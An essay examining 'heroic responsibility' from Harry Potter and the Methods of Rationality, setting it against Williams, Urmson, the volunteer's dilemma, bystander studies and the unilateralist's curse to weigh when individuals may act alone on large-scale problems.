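# Self-appointed heroes: the arguments for and against acting alone on a large scale, and how such actors have fared

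## What heroic responsibility means and who counts as self-appointed

Heroic responsibility is the attitude of holding oneself answerable for whether an outcome comes about, whatever one's role and whoever is officially in charge. The name comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence, published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. The attitude is far older. Reformers, assassins and founders of charities have all decided that something had to happen, that nobody else would do it, and that they would do it themselves without waiting to be asked. Ethicists disagree about when such a person deserves admiration, most sharply when the task affects thousands or millions of people who had no say in it.

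In chapter 75, "Self Actualization Final, Responsibility", Harry Potter and Hermione Granger discuss the bullies whom Hermione and several other girls have been fighting at their school. Hermione thinks the responsible thing to do is to tell Professor McGonagall, a senior teacher, and let her deal with it. Harry answers that Hermione would still be fully responsible after telling McGonagall: "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault." He then rejects the excuses she might offer: that she followed the school rules, that someone else was in charge, or that she tried her best. He says her job ends only when she has "done whatever it takes to protect the other girls, permanently".

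LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, defines heroic responsibility as a duty to "get the job done no matter what", without leaving any part of that duty to somebody else. LessWrong editors added the second part later. The phrase was in use by August 2012, when Yudkowsky recommended a Reddit discussion of it, but the idea is older. LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility* page lists several posts that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, including "Trying to Try" and "Shut up and do the impossible!".

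Neither half of the definition specifies which job. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025), by a LessWrong contributor who writes as Dumbledore's Army, concludes that a James Bond villain who resolves to overthrow the world order, and persists despite society's disapproval, has taken heroic responsibility too. That seems right as a reading of the definition. Whether the attitude is good or bad in a given person must then depend on what she wants and what she is prepared to do for it.

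### Three claims in one speech

Harry treats three claims as one: that I must care whether the outcome occurs, that I must keep acting when the people in charge fail, and that I may do whatever it takes. A person can accept the first two but reject the third. Much of the argument about heroic responsibility arises because people accept different parts of his speech.

Caring whether the outcome occurs is the mildest of these. Someone who cares in this way can't think they have done well just because they filled in the right form, whatever happened to the child it was about. Harry, though, talks about fault, and taken literally his version is false, because a lifeguard who swims as hard as he can and arrives too late is not to blame for the drowning. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* (2012) quote a better interpretation from a reader in a Reddit thread on the chapter, who wrote that responsibility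 here has nothing to do with whose fault an event was and "refers to what you are willing to do about it". According to the podcast's host, Yudkowsky endorsed the thread for its replies, which is some evidence that he intended this reading, although he may not have agreed with every reply. On this view the lifeguard asks what he will do next, such as learn to swim faster or request a second lifeguard, rather than whether he is to blame.

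Ordinarily, if I report a gas leak to the gas company, the leak becomes the company's problem. Under Harry's duty to keep acting when those in charge fail, I would also remain responsible for getting it fixed. Hermione could fulfil this duty without rebelling, by telling McGonagall, watching whether the bullying stops, and going to the headmaster if it doesn't. Much of what people praise as initiative at work follows this pattern. But someone has to decide that the people in charge have failed. They may just be slow, or know something the complainant doesn't, or have weighed the matter and reached a different answer. In Harry's account, Hermione decides for herself whether they have failed.

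Harry also uses his argument about excuses to justify doing whatever it takes, but this step is shaky. An excuse is meant to reduce blame after a failure, whereas a constraint limits what a person may do in the first place. "I followed the rules" may well be a poor excuse for letting a friend come to harm, but it does not follow that no rule binds anyone who is trying to prevent harm. If the only sure way to protect the girls permanently were to cripple the bullies, Hermione would be right to decline, and she would not need an excuse if a bully struck again. Harry's speech contains no such limit, though Yudkowsky and other defenders of the idea have supplied limits elsewhere. The speech also leaves no room for dirty hands, where someone does a serious wrong for the sake of a greater good and remains guilty of the wrong.

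### Two older ideas

Philosophers had debated much of this before 2010. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams used the term "negative responsibility" for the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. He thought utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being that results, were committed to this idea, and he tested it on an invented case. Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, walks into a town square where soldiers have lined up twenty captives against a wall. The captain offers, as a guest's privilege, to let Jim shoot one captive himself and then free the other nineteen. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. The captives beg him to accept.

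For a utilitarian the answer is plain, and Williams conceded that it was probably correct, but he objected to the reasoning behind it. If Jim refuses, twenty people die because the captain has them shot. A theory that treats those deaths as Jim's doing, just as if he had killed them himself, ignores the difference between his agency and the captain's. Williams thought this difference matters to a person's integrity, by which he meant the connection between her actions and the projects and commitments that make her life her own.

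The objection has long been used in disputes about effective altruism, a movement that urges people to do the most good they can with their money and careers. McMahan (2016), in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, described how John Gray had used it against Peter Singer, and replied that it proves too much. If having my own life and projects can release me from the reason I have to save a stranger, it should also release me from the reason I have not to kill her when killing her matters as much to my projects, which nobody accepts. The reply works against anyone who rests the whole case on the importance of personal projects. It is less effective against the other point in the Jim case, that killing a person and failing to stop someone else from killing her may differ in themselves. McMahan does not apply his point to heroes, but it is relevant to them because a person with a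 great mission is unusually likely to think that the mission releases her from ordinary duties, including the duty not to harm.

Under both Harry's doctrine and negative responsibility, another person's choices don't relieve someone of responsibility. But Williams was describing a theory of what everyone is responsible for all the time, whereas Harry describes a stance someone adopts towards a particular job. Negative responsibility is also limited to what a person could have prevented, and Harry removes that limit when he says that trying one's best is no excuse. This is another reason to read him as talking about future effort.

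The other precedent is J. O. Urmson's essay "Saints and Heroes" (1958). Urmson complained that moral theories sorted all actions into duties, permissible actions and wrongs, and so had no category for the act of a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. The act is surely more than permissible, but it was not a duty, since nobody could have told him beforehand that he ought to do it or reproached him for holding back. Philosophers now call such acts supererogatory, meaning beyond duty. Urmson also considered a doctor who volunteers to go to a plague-stricken city. The doctor may have felt that going was his duty, and may say afterwards that he only did his duty, but he could not have demanded the same of his colleagues.

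Harry wavers on which side of Urmson's line heroic responsibility falls. He tells Hermione what being a heroine means, which could be advice for someone who has already chosen to be one. But he also tells her that following the rules does not mean "you've done your duty", which makes the further effort a duty too. If heroic responsibility is a duty for everyone, most people fail at it nearly all the time. If it is a vocation that some people take up, those who decline have done nothing wrong, and the interesting question is what the volunteers may do to everybody else. Urmson's examples give little help with that question, because his soldier and doctor endanger themselves, and admiration for them does not automatically extend to someone whose gamble puts other people at risk.

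### Who counts as self-appointed

A self-appointed actor is someone who takes on a task affecting many people without an office, mandate or request that assigns it to them. An example would be a biologist who believes she can end malaria in a region by releasing mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change built to spread through a wild population. She thinks the health authorities will dither for twenty years while children die, so one night she releases the mosquitoes herself.

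A health minister who orders the same release after following the legal process may be making the same mistake about mosquitoes as she is, but deciding is his job, and voters, courts and colleagues can hold him to account for how he does it. People are appointed to particular tasks, so someone with an official role can still be self-appointed when acting outside it. A nurse is responsible for giving a patient the prescribed drugs, but if she secretly changes the prescription because she thinks the doctor is wrong, she has appointed herself to a task that the hospital gave to him.

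A person whom others ask to help is different again. When a flight attendant asks whether there is a doctor on board, the request gives the passenger who stands up a limited role that she did not have before. She may treat the patient, but she has no authority to overrule the captain's decision about whether to divert the plane.

People who commit civil disobedience are more like the biologist, because they too act without permission and often defy an order. In April 1963, police in Birmingham, Alabama, jailed Martin Luther King for marching in defiance of a court injunction. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), described civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change law or policy. King could not desegregate Birmingham by marching, so he marched openly to persuade the public and its officials to do it. The biologist makes the change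 herself without first persuading anyone, and others learn of it only after it is done.

Whistleblowers also leave the remedy to others. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave internal company documents to the American securities regulator and the press, leaving regulators, legislators and readers to decide how to respond. But nobody appointed Haugen to disclose anything, and a disclosure cannot be taken back. If the leaked document were the recipe for a pathogen, publishing it would itself be the dangerous act. King and Haugen left more of the decision to others than the biologist did, but the difference is one of degree.

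Being self-appointed is also different from acting unilaterally, which means acting on one's own judgement, without the agreement of others who could have acted or who will be affected. A president who orders an air strike without consulting his allies acts unilaterally, but he does so as the holder of an office. A self-appointed campaigner may spend years getting everyone concerned to agree before she acts. The hard cases, such as the biologist's, involve both.

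### What makes an action large

Most self-appointment is harmless, and much of it is admirable. Someone who clears a blocked drain on her street without consulting the council doesn't need to justify her authority to do it. Her action differs from the biologist's in how many people it affects, whether anyone can undo it, and whether those affected have consented.

An action can have some of these features without the others. A stranger who drags an unconscious man out of a river acts without consent, and the rescue is hardly reversible, but it concerns one man who would almost certainly agree. A charity that hands out bed nets against malaria may reach millions of people, but each household can refuse the net, and the charity can stop if the nets turn out to do harm. A gene drive released in mosquitoes has all the features at once. It affects everyone in the region, it may keep spreading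 after its inventor has changed her mind, and no household can opt out. An action is large, in the sense used here, to the extent that it combines these features. Reversibility probably deserves the most weight, because a mistake does far less harm if people can detect and correct it, and because the chance to object afterwards is worth something even to people whom nobody asked beforehand.

By this measure Harry and Hermione are discussing a small matter. The bullies' victims would welcome help, Hermione knows most of the people involved, and if one plan failed, they could try another the following week. The speech is persuasive partly for that reason. Someone who applies the same attitude to the climate, the germ line or the government of a country acts with the same urgency but without most of the conditions that made it safe at school.

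### The positions

Defenders of heroic responsibility hold that far more harm comes from people who wait for someone else to act than from people who step forward. Most of them would keep the duties to care and to persist but limit the permission to do whatever it takes. Some critics grant that the volunteers mean well and judge carefully, but argue that many such people deciding separately will still do too much. Others doubt that good intentions at the outset are much of a guide to how a person will choose after years of power and flattery. Still others would object even to a hero whose judgement was perfect, because nobody gave her the right to decide for everyone else. Some also object to the results so far. In a discussion of *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a participant who often adopts the heroic attitude declined to encourage it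 in others because its track record "seems quite bad" even if one ignores FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a leading donor to the movement before it collapsed in 2022. The two sides therefore disagree about whether anyone can reliably tell that those in charge have failed, whether the heroic attitude would still be effective without the permission to use any means, whether being right confers any authority, and how self-appointed actors have fared.

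## The case for taking responsibility without being asked

Defenders of heroic responsibility argue that some grave problems are nobody's job, and that institutions often fail at the problems that are their job. They add that people who wait for permission leave both kinds of problem unsolved, and conclude that anyone who sees such a problem and can do something about it should take responsibility for the outcome. Much of this argument depends on how people and institutions behave. There is a good deal of evidence about that, and some of it weakens their case.

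### Problems that are nobody's job

In late 2025, a LessWrong contributor explained heroic responsibility with the example of a car dealership that sells a car with a faulty part. When the customer complains, the sales department sends him to the legal department, which sends him to the garage, which can't find a replacement and sends him back. The contributor argued that the owner is responsible for resolving the complaint because it is nobody else's job. Other users replied that an owner who looks after his own business is just doing his job. They preferred the example of a junior employee in the legal department who notices the complaint being passed around and visits each head of department until one agrees to deal with it. One of these users cited E. D. Morel, the shipping clerk who exposed forced labour in the Congo.

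Everyone at the dealership may want the customer to get his part, yet each may have a reason to leave it to a colleague. Diekmann (1985) analysed a game with this structure in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of N players chooses whether to volunteer, without knowing the others' choices. Each volunteer loses c. If at least one player volunteers, everyone receives a benefit b, which is larger than c. If nobody does, everyone receives nothing. A player on her own would volunteer, but with others present she would rather one of them did.

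Suppose the players are alike and each abstains with the same probability q. A player who volunteers gets b − c for certain. A player who abstains gets b unless all N − 1 others abstain too, so her expected payoff is b(1 − q^(N−1)). In equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing her own choice alone, these two amounts must be equal, because otherwise every player would pick the better option. Setting them equal gives q^(N−1) = c/b, and therefore:

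q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The probability that nobody volunteers is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)), where q is each player's chance of not volunteering, N is the number of players, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to each player. If c is a tenth of b, this probability is 1% with two players and rises towards 10% as the group grows.

| Players | Chance that a given player volunteers | Chance that nobody does |
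| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

A larger group contains more possible helpers, but each is so much less likely to help that the chance of nobody helping rises, levelling off at c/b. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies the same reasoning to people who pass someone injured while evacuating a building, and the chance of rescue also levels off as the crowd grows.

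Waiting doesn't benefit even the people who wait, because in this equilibrium abstaining has the same expected payoff as volunteering at once, b − c.

The game also has equilibria in which one known person always volunteers and everybody else relies on her. The job is then certain to get done, and only one person bears the burden. This is probably the defenders' best argument from game theory, because when someone lets it be known that she will see to a problem, the rest don't have to guess whether anyone will. An organisation can get the same result by assigning the job to a named person, and usually should, but it can't assign a job that nobody foresaw. The argument also works only if everyone welcomes the outcome, which is true for the faulty car part but not for every heroic project.

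### What bystanders do

Diekmann connected his game with "diffusion of responsibility", a phrase from the American psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané. In their 1968 experiment, students in New York sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about college life. One of the voices was a recording of a student who seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. By the time the seizure ended, 85% of participants who thought nobody else was listening had gone for help, against 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. After six minutes, when the experimenters stopped waiting, the figures were 100%, 85% and 62%. Many of those who stayed in their rooms were still concerned about the student. Their hands were trembling when the experimenter came in, and they asked whether the student was all right.

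These figures give the chance that each bystander helps, but a victim needs only one helper. If five people each have a 31% chance of going for help, and they choose independently, there is an 84% chance that at least one will go. The chance is 86% for two people at 62% each, and 85% for one person alone. The student with the seizure would have been about equally likely to get help in all three cases.

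Later experiments had similar results, or results more favourable to large groups. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as Diekmann's formula predicts, but that larger groups were more likely to produce a volunteer. The survey of this research in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments generally confirm that each person helps less in a larger group, but generally don't confirm that the group is less likely to produce a helper. In the money-giving experiment reported in *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, people gave less often when others could also give, but the recipients ended up with more.

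*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) suggests that people delay helping when others are present because they hope someone else will do it first. In the experiment, one participant lost money steadily until somebody else paid a fixed sum to stop the loss. Most people who were the only possible helper paid immediately. With two possible helpers, most people waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer. The delay supports this explanation because people who simply felt less responsible in a group would help less often, but would have no reason to help late.

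Victims with more possible helpers still got help sooner and more often. Campos-Mercade thinks this is because about 30% of the participants never helped at all. A victim with one possible helper has a 30% chance of depending on somebody who will never help, but with four possible helpers, the chance that all of them are like that is below 1%. So a crowd is most useful where willing people are scarce. In *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, Campos-Mercade (2020) used laboratory and field data to test the opposite case, and found that one person is more reliable than a group where most people would do the right thing alone.

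In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) gave $10 to every member of a group but one. Anyone who had received the money could give up a small sum so that the remaining member got as much as the giver kept. Depending on the conditions, between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered at the first possible instant, although someone else could have done it. Bergstrom and colleagues call these people "let-me-do-it" types, who would rather do the good deed themselves than see someone else do it. Even at 15%, a random group of ten would contain at least one of them about 80% of the time. The researchers credit such people with the success of Wikipedia and blood banks, and conclude that there are enough of them to overcome free-riding unless a task needs many participants.

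Evidence from real emergencies is even more encouraging. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster for *Would I Be Helped?* (2020). At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and usually several did. Someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present.

This should lead defenders to give up the claim that ordinary people stand and watch unless someone heroic comes along. It does less damage to their argument about neglected problems. In a street fight, everybody can see the danger and whether anyone has stepped in, and Philpot and colleagues counted even a calming gesture as an intervention. Someone who worries about an obscure disease can't see who else is dealing with it, which makes her position more like that of the students at the intercom. She may also have to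 spend years on it. When Bergstrom and colleagues raised the cost of helping from $1 to $4, the share of let-me-do-it types fell from 36% to 19% among participants who knew that the experimenters would identify the helpers, and from 22% to 15% among those who were anonymous. Nobody knows how far it would fall if helping took a whole career, but it would surely fall a long way. So a problem that is hard to see and takes years of work may well go unattended, even in a population full of people who would break up a fight.

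### Problems that are somebody's job

When a health ministry or research funder is already responsible for a problem, defenders of acting alone must show that it is failing. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when an individual can expect to do better than established institutions, Yudkowsky gives three kinds of reasons institutions fail. Decision-makers may gain nothing by deciding well. Decision-makers may lack information that others have. Or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that no single person can improve by behaving differently. For instance, a scientist who thinks the leading journals are bad still has to publish in them if she wants a job.

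Yudkowsky (2017) applied this to his own career in *Hero Licensing*, a dialogue written as a supplement to the book. One speaker is Yudkowsky in 2010. Another, Maude Stevens, refuses to believe that he has found an important and neglected problem, that of making machines that are more intelligent than people pursue the goals people intend. She first says that plenty of researchers must already be working on it. When that proves false, she says that funders must have examined the problem and found it unimportant. He replies that researchers have reached no such consensus. She then suggests that funders are planning to pay for the work later, and he asks where the analysis behind that plan is. Yudkowsky thinks she is reasoning backwards from a conviction that respected people can't have missed something an outsider could see. His simpler explanation is that funders don't earn less when they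 ignore an important problem.

Maude's arguments are weak, but Yudkowsky wrote them for her, and a better critic would grant that institutions have poor incentives and ask how often the outsiders who accuse them are right. An institution with poor incentives may have neglected something, but the incentives alone don't show that it has. Outsiders have incentives too, including the pleasure of having noticed what the experts missed.

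Yudkowsky recognises the danger. In the chapter *Living in an inadequate world* he imagines a careless thinker who dismisses what physicists believe about the Higgs boson because academia is broken, and warns such people that "you will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it". He recommends starting from specific evidence, so someone who suspects that American health care works badly should read the economists who describe its failures in detail rather than deduce them from a general theory of institutions. This is good advice and would prevent the crudest mistakes, but the would-be hero must still decide which economists to believe.

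### Permission to try

*Hero Licensing* takes its title from Yudkowsky's argument with another character, Pat Modesto, about the Harry Potter novel. Yudkowsky has just begun writing it, and thinks he has roughly a 10% chance of making it as successful as it later became, with more reviews than any other Harry Potter story on the main fan fiction site. Pat puts the chance at 0.1% and calls that generous. About 500,000 such stories exist, and Yudkowsky has never written one, consulted any of the established authors or read all the original books. Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license". He thinks that Pat is really asking whether he has enough standing to aim so high, and is using the calculation to justify saying no. He points out that Einstein was a patent examiner before he published his great papers in 1905, so he would have been excluded by a rule that people must earn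 their standing before attempting anything important.

Pat's method is flawed because he assigns probabilities to factors that Yudkowsky himself has named as important and multiplies them together, as if everything had to go right. Almost any ambitious project would look hopeless this way, since the product shrinks with every factor he includes. Projects can also recover from a setback or succeed by another route. But the novel's success is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's confidence than it appears. He wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he knew that the novel had succeeded, and authors seldom write dialogues to vindicate their failures. To judge whether people with his kind of confidence should be believed, one would have to count the others who felt the same and whose stories nobody read.

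Yudkowsky is nevertheless right on the practical question. He wants people to be able to attempt ambitious things without first defending their right to, and there is no argument against this when the attempt is a novel. If the novel is bad, readers close it and the author has lost some time. The same goes for most research, for campaigning, and for starting a charity that people are free to ignore. Most people who wait for an invitation to do such things will never get one, because those who could invite them either haven't noticed the problem or don't think it is one.

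The argument doesn't extend to the biologist who wants to release her mosquitoes. Pat doubts that Yudkowsky will succeed, but the main doubt about the biologist is whether she may proceed at all, even if her success were certain. She also can't adopt Yudkowsky's policy of trying and seeing what happens, because the results may be irreversible. She needs no licence to study gene drives or to argue for using them, but *Hero Licensing* gives her no reason to think that she may use one on everyone else.

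### Countless unsolved problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes on LessWrong, argued in the discussion of late 2025 that if a problem becomes yours because nobody else will solve it, then countless problems are yours. He thought this consequence absurd and asked what defenders meant instead. If they meant that people should work where an hour of their time does the most good, he couldn't see how this differed from the standard advice of effective altruists.

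Defenders replied that nobody can assign a person heroic responsibility. She chooses to take it on, one problem at a time, and then treats every part of that problem as hers, including the parts that belong to another department. If she chooses not to, the problem may go unsolved, but she hasn't failed at anything.

This reply removes the absurdity. It also answers his other question, since effective altruists' advice is mostly about which problem to choose and heroic responsibility is mostly about how to behave after choosing. But the defenders set out to show that someone who is able to act *should* treat the outcome as hers, and the reply shows only that she may. It also brings back the problem they started with, because if each of the students at the intercom may decline the problem without fault, all of them may, and nobody goes for help.

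The most plausible position lies between the two. A person's obligation grows with how much she knows about a problem, how easily she could help and how good her reasons are for thinking that nobody else will. Nearly everyone can find out whether somebody is dealing with a problem and, if not, tell the person who should be. That duty wouldn't take over anyone's life, and fulfilling it would have been enough in the cases of the student with the seizure and the customer with the faulty car. Devoting a decade to fighting an obscure disease is more like volunteering to help in Urmson's plague-stricken city, which others may admire but can't demand.

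### Strain and supporting roles

Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, then a nurse in Canada, considered in 2014 what heroic responsibility would mean on a hospital ward. One of her patients weighed 600 pounds, and his heart and kidneys were failing. The doctor put off connecting him to a ventilator because a man in his condition might then spend six months in hospital. Dixon-Luinenburg was with the patient for twelve hours at a time while he lay confused and struggling for breath, and she gave the extra days of suffering caused by the delay far more weight than the doctor did. She kept hoping for a solution nobody had thought of but couldn't find one, and he ended up on the ventilator anyway.

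Heroic responsibility would probably have added nothing here except distress. The doctor hadn't neglected the patient but disagreed with Dixon-Luinenburg about how to weigh present suffering against future risk, and more determination on her part would not have settled that. She also noticed that the attitude suits some goals better than others. Someone has to invent a technology only once, but a nurse has to look after patients every day, and she doubted that anyone could be heroic about that without leaving nursing to work on the underlying causes.

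Critics added that a hospital would run badly if all its staff acted as heroes. Little would get done if they reopened every decision, and it would be hard to hold anyone to account for a mistake if everyone were responsible for everything. The volunteer's dilemma supports the critics, because a hospital that gives each task to one person has already solved it. That person has no reason to wait for a colleague to act. A nurse who reports a symptom, and reports it again when the doctor doesn't respond, makes this arrangement work better. But if she treats every colleague's task as one she might take over, her colleagues no longer know who will do what.

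The strain can be worse outside work. One participant in the 2025 discussion described a friendship with a woman who threatened suicide and told him that it would be his fault if her life was ruined. He wrote that the idea of heroic responsibility had been "immensely toxic" to him there, and that he got out only by deciding that her life was hers to fix. Others answered that a responsibility somebody forces on you is not the heroic kind. He replied, fairly, that Harry tells Hermione that whatever happens is always her fault, and makes no exception for friends who use the idea against her. People can also overload themselves without pressure from others. The participant who declined to encourage the attitude in the discussion of *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process* thought that it predictably leads people to "bite off more than they can chew".

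Dixon-Luinenburg defended people who would rather support someone else's project than lead one. In "The Importance of Sidekicks" (2015) she wrote that people in the LessWrong community had made her feel she owed it to the world to become ambitious, and that she had thought of leaving because of it. She replied that Frodo needed Samwise, and that capable helpers are in shorter supply than heroes. The essay drew more than 200 comments, including an endorsement and an apology from Yudkowsky. Her argument also fits Bergstrom and colleagues' finding that eager volunteers are enough only when a task doesn't need many people, since most grave problems do. A helper can still be fully responsible for her own part. Several people in the 2025 discussion said that the most valuable employees see a task through without the owner having to think about it again.

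### The limits defenders set

In that discussion, defenders put two restrictions on the hero. She may not breach moral constraints, such as the prohibitions on killing and stealing, however much good she expects to come of it. She also may not engage in motivated reasoning, which means arguing herself into a conclusion she already wanted. One defender added that she must recognise when a project is no longer worth pursuing, and stop. Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that people should keep to ethical rules even when breaking them seems to serve the greater good, so defenders did not invent these restrictions as excuses after the fact.

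A later passage of the novel suggests a better reading of "whatever it takes" than the literal one, which leaves no room for these limits. It says that in an extreme case one should decide what is right and do it "no matter the cost to yourself", even if that means changing one's role. On this reading, the hero accepts any embarrassment, tedium or danger, and does work that is beneath her or outside her job, but she may not make other people bear the burden. Most of what Harry tells Hermione still holds, because the excuses he rejects are mainly about whose job it is and how hard she tried.

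Harry also says that following the school rules is no excuse, but this excuse is harder to dismiss. The hero has to distinguish rules that merely keep a school running from rules that protect other people, and she has to do it while one of them is in her way. Even rules that protect people have exceptions. A participant in the 2025 discussion offered Oskar Schindler as a model of heroic responsibility. Schindler saved about 1,200 Jews during the Second World War by employing them in his factories, and he bribed and deceived German officials to do it. Hardly anyone thinks he was wrong to lie to them. A defender can say that people engaged in murder have no claim to the truth, which seems correct. But a hero who believes her opponents are bringing about a comparable disaster will think the same exception covers her.

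The restriction on motivated reasoning is meant to prevent that, but it is much harder to obey than the other of the two. People usually know when they are lying or stealing money, but they usually don't notice when they are reasoning towards a conclusion they wanted, because it feels like ordinary reasoning. A hero can reduce the risk by putting her plan to people who have nothing to gain from it and giving it up if they are not convinced. She is then no longer the only judge of what the job requires, and Harry doesn't suggest in his speech that Hermione should accept any other judge.

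## Why many well-meaning people acting alone do too much

Suppose a hero obeys both the defenders' restrictions. She respects moral constraints, reasons honestly and wants only what is best for everyone. Her judgement is imperfect but unbiased, so she overestimates a plan's value about as often as she underestimates it. There is still reason to worry about her, because other people like her may be considering the same plan. If each of them can carry it out alone, it will go ahead as soon as one of them thinks it is a good idea, even if all the others think it is terrible.

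Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, called this tendency the unilateralist's curse. In one of their invented examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of the scientists think it too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The paper also gives the real example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* thought the secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong, but its decision alone was enough to end the secrecy that all four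 governments had chosen.

Here people disagree about whether the act is good, unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone agrees that it is but hopes someone else will take on the burden.

### The model

In a simple model, N people can each start the same initiative alone. Its true value to the world, V*, is positive if the initiative is good and negative if it is harmful. Nobody knows V*. Each person's estimate equals V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent, so knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's. Each person acts if her estimate is above zero.

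Now suppose the initiative is harmful. A person will start it by mistake only if her error is large enough to hide the harm, which means larger than −V*. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, she refrains with probability F(−V*) and acts with probability 1 − F(−V*). Nothing happens only if all N people refrain. Because their errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The probability P that somebody starts the harmful initiative is therefore:

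P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If V* is −1, the harm is as large as a typical error in judging it. F(1) is about 0.84, so one person deciding alone has a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 82% with ten. The table applies the same formula to other values.

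| True value V* | 1 person | 4 people | 5 people | 10 people | 20 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 31% | 77% | 84% | 98% | over 99% |
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 58% | 82% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.7% |

The table measures harm in units of people's typical error, not in lives or money, so the bottom row doesn't show that people rarely go ahead with very harmful plans. A plan that would kill a million people belongs near the top if informed estimates of its effects differ by millions. The initiatives to worry about are those whose effects are hard to judge, however large those effects are.

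Nobody in the model is selfish, reckless or, on average, optimistic. When a plan is harmful, with V* = −1, each person judges it correctly 84% of the time. The group does badly because the person with the most favourable estimate decides whether the plan goes ahead.

Auctions have the same structure. Suppose several oil companies bid for a field that is worth the same to all of them, and their estimates of its value are right on average. The company with the highest estimate will tend to win, and its estimate is probably too high, so it will overpay unless it allows for this. Economists call this the winner's curse. On the assumptions above, the highest of five estimates exceeds the true value by 1.16 standard deviations on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. People acting alone don't take a vote, so they don't benefit from Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a large group of moderately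 reliable people will usually be right if it goes by the majority.

### Ways to correct for the curse

Under the principle of conformity, people in this position should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the tendency to do too much. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

The most obvious remedy is for everyone to share their evidence and reasoning. If the five people facing V* = −1 averaged their estimates and acted only if the average was positive, the chance of a mistake would fall from 58% to about 1%. But people who could act may not know of one another, and discussion doesn't always produce agreement. Sometimes discussion is itself dangerous, since the scientists with the airborne HIV can't ask every other laboratory whether to reveal it without revealing it.

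Someone who can't consult the others can still allow for them. Her decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so she should ask what the initiative is worth on the assumption that hers is the most favourable estimate of all. In the notation of Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, "win" means being the person whose decision settles the matter, and Bayes' rule gives:

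P(V* | win) = P(win | V*) × P(V*) / P(win)

She should act only if the expected value under this revised distribution is positive. In practice this means setting a threshold T above zero and acting only if her estimate exceeds it. The best threshold for N people is the T that maximises

∫ V × P(V) × [1 − (1 − F(V − T))^N] dV

Here P(V) is the probability density of initiatives with true value V, and F(V − T) is the chance that one person's estimate exceeds T. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one person acts, and the integral is the expected benefit to the world.

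A person deciding alone should act if they estimate that an initiative's value is above zero. With two people, the best threshold is 0.54, and with four it is about 1. These figures assume that initiatives' values average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that errors in estimating them are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. They also assume that everyone knows this, how many others there are, and that the others use the same threshold. If four people raise their threshold from zero to 1, the chance that at least one of them starts an initiative worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%. The chance that at least one starts an initiative worth +1 also falls, from almost 100% to 94%.

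Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this calculation. They are surely right about the exact figures, but the underlying question is easier to answer. The biologist with her gene-drive mosquitoes can ask how many other people could have released something similar, and why none of them has. If twenty laboratories could have done it and all held back, she needs a reason other than the strength of her conviction to think she knows something they don't.

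She may also keep her opinion but let someone else decide. Bostrom and colleagues sum up this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest person may act, the chance of a mistake returns to 16%, because only one person's judgment counts. A majority vote is better, since one person's error rarely decides the outcome. The table compares these rules for five people.

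| Rule | Harmful initiative (V* = −1) goes ahead | Good initiative (V* = +1) goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each acts on her own estimate | 58% | over 99% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Act on the average estimate | 1% | 99% |

Biologists used a rule of this kind in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They kept to the moratorium until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can't hold a vote imagine one and act only if a majority would approve.

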